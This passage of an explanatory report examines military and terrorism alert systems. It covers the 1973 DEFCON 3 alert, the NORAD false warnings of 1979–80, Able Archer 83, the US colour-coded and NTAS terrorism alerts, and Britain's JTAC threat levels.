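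Accounts also differ on why Washington raised the alert level. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that declassified CIA briefings pointed to intelligence about a Soviet delivery of nuclear weapons to Egypt. The OSD Historical Office traces the decision to Brezhnev's letter and signs that Soviet troops might move. A suspected nuclear shipment would be a much stronger reason to ready nuclear forces than a letter about a cease-fire, but it would not explain why the group thought it could tell Moscow what it wanted by changing the alert level.

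The alert probably did not stop a Soviet intervention, because there is little evidence that Brezhnev had planned one. It may still have made one less likely. Some of his Politburo colleagues wanted a more forceful policy, and a weak American response could have helped their case. But the alert also gave them an argument, and they advised Brezhnev to mobilise Soviet forces in response. He refused, and said of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." If he had taken their advice, the alert would have led to a Soviet mobilisation during a crisis that had begun with a bluff.

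### Preparing forces and sending a message

The trouble in 1973 came largely from using one alert level for two purposes. Kissinger's group wanted American forces to be ready in case Soviet troops landed in Egypt, and it wanted Moscow to see that they were ready. A government should prepare quietly and reverse its preparations once the danger has passed, but the other side has to notice a warning, and the government sending it has to worry about how every later step will look.

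That is why Kissinger could ask for secrecy and then help to send carriers through the Mediterranean within the hour. It also explains why the alert level stayed up after a Soviet landing no longer seemed likely, when there were military grounds for lowering it. Kissinger waited until midnight, keeping many thousands of people on alert that day, so that the alert would not look like a political move, which it partly was.

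A change of alert level is also a vague message. Moscow could not tell from DEFCON 3 alone what the United States objected to or what would end the alert. An adversary who sees the preparations without knowing the reason has to guess at it, and Dobrynin attributed the alert to Watergate.

The officials who raised the alert level could not control what other people said about it afterwards. On the morning of 26 October 1973, Schlesinger told reporters that the United States and the Soviet Union had been "very far away from a confrontation". That afternoon Nixon, who was fighting to keep his presidency, called it the most difficult crisis since the Cuban missile crisis and took credit for resolving it. Kissinger thought this had publicly humiliated Brezhnev, and he asked Haig to call Dobrynin and explain that Nixon had not really meant it.

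Scott Sagan examined the use of alerts in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), before his work on accidents during the Cuban alert. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, which he later wrote with the historian Jeremi Suri, describes how Nixon put US forces on nuclear alert in October 1969 to signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever it took to end the Vietnam War. Gates, by contrast, had wanted the 1960 alert to improve communications without attracting attention. The commands carrying out these orders could not be expected to know whether an alert was meant as a signal.

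Kissinger's group could have avoided some of the confusion by sending its letter to Brezhnev when it ordered the higher alert level, so that Moscow knew what the alert was about. The two governments had an agreement on preventing nuclear war, and Dobrynin advised Moscow to use Article IV to ask for the reasons behind the alert. But he wanted the Soviet Union to announce the request publicly, to counter the White House's claim that it had made Moscow back down.

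## False warnings in 1979 and 1980 and the Able Archer exercise of 1983

In 1973 American officials raised the alert level in response to an actual letter and Soviet divisions. In 1979 and 1980 fighters took off and bomber crews started their engines because computer screens showed Soviet missiles that did not exist. Officers discovered these mistakes within minutes by checking the screens against satellites and radars. In 1983 Soviet aircraft went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, and American generals could not learn the reason from satellites or radars.

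### The ladder of warning conferences

Three telephone conferences, each with more senior people than the last, stood between a missile warning and a decision to retaliate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the conferences and gives the number held. Four command posts took part from the start: NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland.

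| Conference | Who joined | What it was for | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Deciding whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,850, including 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Judging the threat and taking first steps to help forces survive | 4 |
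| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Dealing with a threat that persisted | 0 |

The duty officers held about seven missile display conferences a day. Satellites detect a launch by the heat of the rocket motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. NORAD kept the satellites sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they regularly detected harmless sources of heat too. The commander of NORAD ended each conference by judging whether there was a threat.

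The first conference only evaluated data. A threat assessment conference also set some forces moving, including the airborne command posts, aircraft from which leaders could direct a war if their headquarters were destroyed. SAC's bombers followed a separate and more cautious rule. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to ready the ones on the ground after any warning, "however unlikely". Starting the engines takes little effort and can be reversed, whereas bombers caught on the ground are lost, so by the cost-loss rule even a very small probability of attack justifies starting them.

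The main protection against escalating an alert too far was a second kind of sensor. Satellites detect a missile's heat and radars track the missile itself, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The order in which sensors would detect an attack also matters. On 21 June 1978 a computer error at a radar caused a seven-minute threat assessment conference. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, often listened in on these calls. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) pointed out that an attack was very unlikely from the start because this radar would be among the last to detect a real one.

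By 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have opened an emergency call to Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

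Sensors could also detect a real missile without showing its purpose. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one early track was consistent with an impact in Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. The incident also led to a threat assessment conference.

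### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Press reports blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

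The computers automatically passed the false warning on to the other command posts, and the Pentagon's duty officer opened a threat assessment conference. According to Brown's explanation to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They could tell because some sensors sent data directly to their posts as well as through NORAD. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, so nobody called a missile attack conference.

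Even so, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that the procedures for launching these aircraft needed review.

Accounts of how much further the alert went conflict, and the disagreement remains unresolved. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also says that both forces were on full alert. According to a later National Security Archive summary, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. Brown wrote that the conference had already dismissed the warning by then. His account is the most detailed, and he could question the people involved, but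 he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that America's top leaders had not been told about it at the time. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the reply needlessly insulting. He also warned colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that people had become complacent about them.

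### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, less than two minutes after the first warning.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timings. After six minutes SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and its duty officer opened a missile display conference. Then the screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly already landed.

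By this time, according to Hart and Goldwater, all four posts were convinced that the data were false. The duty officer nevertheless moved up to a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the higher-level conference triggered planned actions. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

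The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents, according to a later figure from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them an attack message with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending.

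On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts this alarm as leading to a fifth threat assessment conference, whereas Hart and Goldwater count only four conferences. Hart and Goldwater are probably right, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote the same day, records that officers handled the alarm without convening one.

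The June alarms were easier to recognise as false than the November one because the posts saw different numbers. In November they all saw the same attack, but one computer fed all their screens, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, though it might have looked like it. In both cases the sensors' direct lines provided the independent check.

NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a screen showing what it sent to the other posts. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This check made false alarms less likely but took a little time. NORAD also got a separate $16 million test centre to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false warning.

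According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, one of these alarms led Odom to wake Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then call back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the growing missile count.

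### How dangerous the false alarms were

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false data, but people had recognized it as false, and only people could order an attack. GAO, however, thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two judgements are compatible, since the alarms could have frightened Soviet leaders without making an American launch more likely.

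Scott Sagan objects that the alarms came at fairly lucky moments. If they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers. This criticism is fair. Sensors that showed no launch would have been just as reassuring in a political crisis, but during a Soviet test they would have shown a real one.

The controllers had recognised false data well, but there had been "an air of confusion" afterwards, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a run of false data. Brown also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one. In his 1980 memo, which was blunter than his report on the November alarm, he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

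The senators also recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from that of responding to it. That separation has since weakened. According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, Strategic Command, which now runs the US nuclear forces, has become more central to assessing attacks and may open the emergency conference itself. It also briefs the president on options for striking back.

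After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. A defence official would not assure them that this could not happen, but said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

### RYAN and the Soviet search for signs of war

The Soviet Union was meanwhile looking for signs of an attack that would appear before a missile launch. Under a programme called RYAN, a Russian acronym for a sudden nuclear missile attack, Soviet intelligence officers abroad searched for evidence that the West was planning to strike first. Officers in London were to watch for signs such as lights on late in government offices, unusual numbers of cars parked outside, and changes in blood donation. These all have ordinary explanations, so they are weak indicators unless the people collecting them know how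 often they occur in peacetime.

Much of what Western governments learned about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a letter by the retiring head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, summarises his account. The London office ignored Moscow's requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent some reports, which Moscow treated as evidence even though its own demands had helped to produce them. Gordievsky never believed there was a threat, and he later thought the reports might have fed the fear of war.

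According to Gordievsky, KGB officers in Moscow had decided by March 1983 that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for that November, would make excellent cover for an attack. They expected the attack to come while NATO was at an alert level called State Orange.

### What happened during Able Archer

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters rehearsed moving up the alert levels to the release of nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the 1983 exercise to 7–11 November, but Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, remembered it starting on 3 November and going straight to a simulated State Orange. According to the National Security Archive, that year's exercise had new features that the Soviets could have misread.

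On 5 November Perroots read a report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to all the regiments, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance, and Perroots's analysts suspected that its crews were loading real weapons of a kind they had never loaded.

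Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether American forces should raise their real readiness. Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify that and advised him to keep watching, and the real alert level did not change.

In December Perroots learned that another Soviet force, the 4th Air Army, had also gone on alert and had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He also learned that Soviet air units had secretly stopped flying at the start of November and that American intelligence had not noticed for a week, partly because a weekend and a Soviet holiday on 7 November seemed to explain the lack of flights. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from the holiday, since a lack of flights at that time of year could not serve as an indicator.

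### Was there a real war scare?

Perroots's letter led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House, to investigate. In its secret 1990 report, the board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a ..." (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983*, 2015). It called the decision not to raise readiness "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists evidence from the report, including nuclear weapons moved from storage to forward positions, an unusually large number of reconnaissance flights, and a rise in readiness across Soviet forces that ended when Able Archer did.

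The historian Simon Miles, drawing on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that there was no real war scare and that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. American analysts had reached a similar view in a 1984 intelligence estimate. They acknowledged the elaborate Soviet reaction but judged that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war.

Some of the evidence in Perroots's letter supports the sceptics. Gordievsky, the main witness to Soviet fear, knew nothing about the military alert, and he suspected that RYAN might be a ploy in Moscow's internal politics. The Soviet alert also began before Able Archer, whichever start date is used. It therefore cannot have been a panicked response to NATO's actions during the exercise, although it may have been a precaution by people who expected the exercise to be cover for an attack.

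US intelligence agencies repeatedly told Perroots that they would have detected more if the alert had been real. This is the sceptics' weakest argument, and he called it "whistling through the graveyard". The agencies had missed a halt in flying for a week, so their failure to see other preparations proves little.

The Soviet air alert is well documented, but the evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week is much weaker. Arming some squadrons for the length of an exercise looks more like a precaution than preparation for war. A precautionary alert can still be dangerous, because if Minter had raised the actual readiness of his forces while NATO was simulating State Orange, Soviet analysts would have seen almost exactly what they had predicted.

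### How two cautious ladders can drive each other up

A rival's readiness is a useful indicator only if it rises more often before an attack than at other times. The warning sign in the earlier worked example justified a partial alert because it appeared in only 5% of harmless weeks. Suppose the sign is a Soviet air alert, and that during a NATO exercise the Soviets go on alert as a precaution in 60% of harmless weeks. The sign then raises the probability of danger only from 1% to about 1.5%, and the right choice is to do nothing.

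Perroots reasoned similarly when he told Minter that the Soviet alert was probably a reaction to the exercise. The board was right that he lacked important information, but his explanation of the information he had was sensible.

A commander who overlooks this effect takes the rival's response to his own actions as fresh evidence of hostility. A simple model shows how far that can go. Suppose NATO raises its readiness by 1 unit, the Soviet Union responds to any NATO increase with a fraction *s* of it, and NATO responds to any Soviet increase with a fraction *n*. NATO's total increase, after all the rounds of response, is

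1 + ns + (ns)² + … = 1/(1 − ns), as long as ns is less than 1.

If each side responds with half of what it sees, NATO's initial precaution of one unit grows to 1.33 units. If each responds with 90%, it grows to about 5.3. If each fully matches the other, both keep rising until they reach the top of their alert ladders. This can happen without either side wanting war or making a wild decision at any step. In 1983, Perroots's advice reduced NATO's response, *n*, to zero, which ended the process after the Soviet response.

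Refusing to respond is risky because the alert might be the start of a real attack. A government can reduce the risk of both overreaction and inaction by explaining its exercises and alerts to the other side, and the 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents could be used for this. It can also choose precautions that protect its forces without making them look readier to strike. Better intelligence about the rival's forces is of limited help if it doesn't explain why they are acting as they are. Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known in November what he found out later.

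## Terrorism alert levels in the United States and Britain

The US government introduced a colour-coded alert scale for terrorism, the Homeland Security Advisory System, in 2002. Unlike a general raising a readiness level, it could not order most of the police forces, hospitals and power plants it wanted to reach to act on an alert. It kept the system until April 2011, although many of these organisations had stopped responding years earlier. The replacement system issues alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date. Britain also publishes a five-level terrorism scale, but intelligence analysts set the level independently of ministers, who decide separately how to respond.

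### The five colours

Tom Ridge, then head of the White House Office of Homeland Security, announced the US terrorism alert system on 12 March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. The levels were green for low risk, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. "Risk" covered both how likely an attack was and how serious it would be. The American Psychological Association considered this a problem and suggested separating the two, so that yellow might mean a small chance of a very serious attack.

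At first, the attorney general set the level. In February 2003 this power passed to Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. He consulted the Homeland Security Council, which included the president and several cabinet members, and the president would have decided if the council could not agree. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), officials chose a level by considering how credible, well corroborated, specific and imminent a threat was, and how bad the attack would be, but they conceded that the process was "inherently judgmental and subjective".

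Civilian federal agencies had to follow the colour-coded alerts, while states, cities and companies could ignore them. An orange alert therefore set the readiness level of a federal office, but for a local police station it only indicated the level of threat.

In *Color Bind*, Shapiro and Cohen (2007), two political scientists at Stanford, traced the origins of the US colour-coded system through interviews with officials. Its designers had studied DEFCON and other military scales, and they planned to give agencies and local officials twelve months to write down what each would do at each level. But the agencies and cities had more urgent work, and presumably each expected somebody else to do it. The protocols never appeared, so the colours went into use without the lists of planned actions that lie behind each DEFCON level.

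### Eight alerts in four years

The government raised the level from yellow eight times. The first five alerts covered the whole country.

| Dates | Level | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | A senior al-Qaeda operative's debriefings pointed to attacks around the anniversary of September 11 |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Reports of al-Qaeda plans against apartment buildings, hotels and other lightly guarded targets |
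| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange | Attacks expected in response to a US-led war in Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, and reports of possible attacks in the United States |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange | A large increase in reports of possible attacks around the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange for financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Unusually specific information about al-Qaeda's targets |
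| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange for mass transit | The London bombings |
| From 10 August 2006 | Red for flights from Britain to the US, reduced to orange on 13 August; orange for other commercial flights | To match Britain's alert level and guard against remaining plotters and copycats |

When officials lowered the level, they usually said that the dangerous date had passed or that fewer reports were coming in. According to Shapiro and Cohen, none of the alerts ended because police had broken up a terrorist cell.

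The level never went below yellow, according to the Texas television station KVIA's timeline of the system. The most likely reason is that nobody in charge had anything to gain from lowering it, and keeping it at yellow required no explanation. To lower it to blue, the secretary would have had to declare the risk "general" rather than "significant", with no published criterion to support him, and he would have been blamed if an attack had followed.

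An alert level that never changes carries no information, and at least one court treated it that way. An online encyclopedia's entry on the *Homeland Security Advisory System* quotes judges who refused to accept the yellow level as a justification for searches at a protest, noting that it had been in place for most of the system's existence.

### Hearing about an alert from the media

GAO asked federal agencies, states and territories about the three nationwide alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. Of those that answered, 16 of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states had learned of at least one alert from the media before they heard from the Department of Homeland Security. In May 2003 some journalists reported the rise in the alert level before the department had decided on it, because the department had told them to expect a press conference. State and local officials then had to take calls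 from the public about an alert they could not explain.

Many of them did not learn what the danger was either. After the December 2003 alert, 24 of 25 agencies said it would have helped to know when an attack might come, and 34 of 41 states wanted to know which regions or industries were at risk. The department was improving, though, as 22 states received information about particular regions or industries in December, up from 9 of 42 in March.

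Vague alerts made it hard to concentrate protection where it was needed. One federal agency took extra measures at all its facilities because it could not tell which were in danger. Three states said the Department of Homeland Security had asked them to protect particular sites, including some that had closed. The department had drawn up its first list of sites without consulting the states because planning for the Iraq war was secret.

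Lowering the alert level also caused confusion. In January 2004, one agency kept and paid for its orange-level measures for an extra week because nobody had told it whether Washington, D.C., would stay at heightened security after the national level fell.

Nobody knows what the alerts cost in total. Among the federal agencies that reported extra costs to GAO, the average ranged from about $190 to about $3.7 million a day. For the alerts of March and May 2003, which together lasted 40 days, the extra local costs that states reported ranged from about $2,800 in one state to about $28 million in another. In two much-publicised estimates, the US Conference of Mayors calculated that cities were spending $69.5 million a week, and a director at a Washington think tank put the national cost at $1 billion a week. GAO trusted neither estimate, because only 12% of the mayors had answered the Conference's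 survey and the director had simply divided the money Congress appropriated for a wartime security plan by the number of weeks the plan lasted.

GAO's figures leave out the cost of moving staff from other work. One agency closed a building entrance and sent its guards on patrol, which added no recorded cost. Another said that the alerts had kept it from deterring ordinary crime.

The Department of Homeland Security did little to find out what losses the alerts averted, which the cost-loss rule weighs against the cost of protection. During the December 2003 alert, it asked 33 of 40 states what security measures they had taken, but asked only 8 of them whether the measures had worked.

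### Why an independent body would act on a colour

The federal government could not order a city or a company to hire guards, so it had to convince them that guards were worth paying for. According to Shapiro and Cohen, a government can do this by sharing enough information for others to judge the danger themselves, or by earning enough trust that they accept a warning based on the colour alone. They argue that the colour system did neither.

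They set out the reasoning with Bayes's rule, the formula behind the probabilities in the earlier worked example. If A is an attack and B is an alert, the probability of an attack given an alert is

Pr(A|B) = Pr(B|A) × Pr(A) / Pr(B).

Pr(B|A) is how often people think the government would raise the level before a real attack. Pr(B) is how often they think it raises the level at all, including for false alarms. Because both are beliefs, an alert with no attack after it weakens the next one, even if the intelligence is as good as ever. An alert that covers N possible targets also divides the danger among them, so the risk to each is Pr(A|B)/N if all are equally likely to be hit.

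A hypothetical example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that attacks happen in 1% of months, and that people expect an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of harmless months. An alert then raises the probability of an attack to about 14%. If a run of false alarms leads people to expect alerts in 20% of harmless months, an alert raises the probability to only about 4%. But even when people trust the alert, the risk to any one of 10,000 possible targets is just 1 in 72,000. If the alert covers only 100 targets, the risk to each rises to 1 in 720. In this example, narrowing the alert this way would do far more to persuade a plant manager than restoring the lost trust.

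Even so, Shapiro and Cohen think the government should rely mainly on trust. Specific information can expose an intelligence source. It also leads everyone who does not receive it to relax, and terrorists can attack them instead. The group that bombed Bali in October 2002 had first considered attacking the US embassy in Jakarta, but chose easier targets after seeing that it was well guarded.

Trust in terrorism alerts is unusually hard to maintain. After a weather warning, people can see whether the storm came. If a terrorism alert scares off an attacker, the public sees nothing happen and may mistake the success for a false alarm. Politicians can claim that the alert worked, but they have a reason to claim this whether or not it is true.

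### Why the response faded

In September 2002 the Phoenix police responded to the first orange alert by putting officers on twelve-hour shifts. They did nothing as drastic for later alerts. Utah raised its state level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for later ones. In polls from around 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current colour, but only 9% said they had changed their daily routine because of the alerts. According to Shapiro and Cohen, by late 2004 law enforcement had all but ignored the system.

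These cases do not show how much false alarms affected the response to alerts, because the alerts caused other problems too. Utah's officials held back because the alerts lacked specific information, which would have been a problem even if every alert had been correct. Other agencies and states told GAO that more than a few days at orange drained their security staff, which they called "code-orange alert fatigue".

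Another, less worrying reason spending fell was that some agencies had raised their everyday security between alerts, so they had less to add when the next one came. Of the 15 agencies that reported extra costs for both the March and December 2003 alerts, 11 had lower daily costs overall by December, and five of those 11 gave this explanation. Falling costs are therefore a poor measure of lost trust. These cases also show how temporary measures can become permanent without anyone deciding that the long-term danger justifies them.

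The right remedy depends on the cause. Raising the level less often would reduce disbelief, but Utah would still not know what to protect. Even a very specific alert can exhaust the guards if it lasts for a month.

### Agreeing on the measures in advance

Even an official who trusted the alert might not have known what to do at red. The department's review of its large national exercises in 2003 and 2005 found great uncertainty over which agencies would take which protective actions. One major city planned to evacuate its residents into a neighbouring state if a radioactive cloud threatened them, but it had never told that state, which planned to close its highways during a red alert. Each plan was sensible by itself, but if both had been followed, evacuees would have found the highways closed.

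Shapiro and Cohen propose that the federal government negotiate specific measures with states, cities and companies in advance, and agree with them on how strong the intelligence must be before it requests each one. The alert colour alone would require only cheap steps, such as updating telephone lists. More expensive measures, such as doubling the guards at certain plants, would apply only in regions where the government requested them. A company that received a request could infer that the evidence was strong without seeing it. The negotiations should also build trust, since people are more willing to comply with an authority if they think its procedures are fair.

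But agencies failed to do much the same work in 2002. Shapiro and Cohen would make this work a condition of federal security grants, beginning with the 46 most threatened urban areas. Cities would then have a reason to negotiate, but a company that receives no grant would still have little reason to take part.

France's Vigipirate plan already required particular actions at each alert level, such as extra checks at government buildings, and the prime minister's office controlled the level. The American government would have needed significant new legislation to impose such a plan on the states.

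### Suspicions of political use

When the administration lowered the level in February 2003, it cited a review of the intelligence and the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. An anonymous official told the press that the administration also wanted to be able to raise the level when the approaching war with Iraq began without going to red, which would have meant closing public facilities and might have caused panic. The administration raised the level back to orange on 17 March. Because green and blue were unused and red was too disruptive, the secretary had only two nationwide levels to work with, and he could not raise the level for the war unless he had first lowered it.

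The alert of August 2004, three months before a presidential election, drew more serious accusations. The Democratic politician Howard Dean said it was impossible to know how much of the alert was real and how much was politics. In a poll that week, 40% of Americans thought that rises in the alert level were at least partly political. Shapiro and Cohen also cite research showing that President Bush's approval rating rose by nearly 3% after major terrorism warnings.

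In May 2005, after leaving office, Ridge said that some people had at times been "really aggressive about raising" the alert level, and that his side had answered, "For that?" Shapiro and Cohen take this as tacit confirmation that political pressure had influenced the alerts. The remark is better evidence that colleagues pressed for alerts on thin grounds than that they wanted to win votes, since Ridge did not mention a motive and an official may push for an alert out of honest fear. The August 2004 alert is also an odd one to suspect of political motives, because it rested on more specific information than the earlier ones. But the president's own appointees set the level using secret evidence, so they could not convincingly clear themselves.

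In September 2003 the department tried to restore confidence by adopting an internal rule that it would raise the level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". In July 2005 it raised the level for mass transit, although Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about an attack in the United States. A narrow alert that takes few resources can be justified after bombings in an allied capital, because copycat attacks become more likely. The department was wrong to promise a threshold that would have ruled out such an alert.

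### Alerts with an expiry date

In July 2009 the department announced a 60-day review of the colour-coded system, according to the website Security Debrief. The task force that carried it out found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, but its members disagreed about whether to keep some form of colour code.

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded levels in April 2011. According to Mayer's *Back to the future on security alerts* (2015), it had just two levels, and the stronger alert is for a threat that officials consider "credible, specific, and impending in the very near term". Each alert includes an expected expiry date. The secretary can amend, extend or cancel the alert before then, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*.

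An alert with an expiry date ends unless an official decides that the danger continues. Under the colour system, by contrast, an official who wanted to lower the level had to announce that the danger had passed and take the blame if it had not. A distant agency also knows from the date when to send its extra guards home, which would have helped the one that stayed at orange for an additional week in 2004. The drawback is that officials have to guess the date early on, and a terrorist who reads it can wait until it passes.

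Four years after the change, *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) described the new system as "silent since its inception". There may have been no threat specific enough to justify an alert. But if alerts require specific evidence, officials cannot use them to call for modest precautions when the evidence is vague, and the earlier worked example showed that a partial alert can be worthwhile at a probability of only 5%. Police forces and companies also get no practice in responding when no alerts are issued for years. The system now issues bulletins as well as alerts, which may help.

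### Britain's independent assessment

Britain's national threat level comes from the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC). It works at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic security service, which also has an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies* defines the five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Low | Very little chance of an attack |
| Moderate | An attack could happen but probably will not |
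| Substantial | An attack will probably happen |
| Severe | A very strong chance of an attack |
| Critical | A very strong chance of an attack soon |

The five British levels describe only how likely an attack is, whereas the American colours also reflected how severe it would be. The British levels do not require anyone to act. According to the police advice service ProtectUK, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) considers the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and the likely timescale when setting the level.

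Britain used to tell the public less about terrorist threats. Under the earlier practice Shapiro and Cohen describe, JTAC's assessments went to government departments, police and the operators of critical infrastructure, and the public heard about a threat only if people could do something to protect themselves.

JTAC is independent of ministers but still part of the government. Its head answers to the director general of MI5, and a board chaired by the Cabinet Office monitors how well JTAC serves other departments, according to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*.

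On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) raised the UK's national terrorism threat level from substantial to severe, the day after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London. The Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) says severe means an attack is highly likely in the next six months. It says the change also reflected a threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups that had been rising for some time. The level was still severe on 22 September 2026, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

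Ministers decided on the response themselves, as the "severe" level did not trigger any of it automatically. They added £25 million for protecting Jewish communities, bringing the year's total to £58 million, and promised to speed up legislation against people acting for hostile states. The money went to police patrols and to security at synagogues, schools and community centres, which directed it to the people most at risk. A national alert level cannot single them out.

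This separation would have removed the main reason for suspicion in 2004, since JTAC's analysts are not elected. They also have less reason to lower the level to leave room for a later rise, as the Americans did before the Iraq war, because their levels do not close public buildings. Hart and Goldwater had recommended a similar separation for missile warnings in 1980. However, a hospital manager who hears "severe" still has to decide what to do, and may not know what nearby hospitals have decided. Independent assessment makes the level more believable, but it does not coordinate responses as a shared readiness level is meant to.

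British levels have no expiry date, although JTAC keeps them under review. The previous period at severe lasted only from November 2021 to February 2022, but the substantial level that followed stayed in place for more than four years, long enough for people to stop noticing it. JTAC can at least use the six-month definition to check its judgement. If attacks rarely followed when it called them highly likely, that would suggest it was setting the level too high. But police stop some plots, so six months without an attack does not by itself mean that the analysts were wrong.

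## Emergency classes at nuclear power plants

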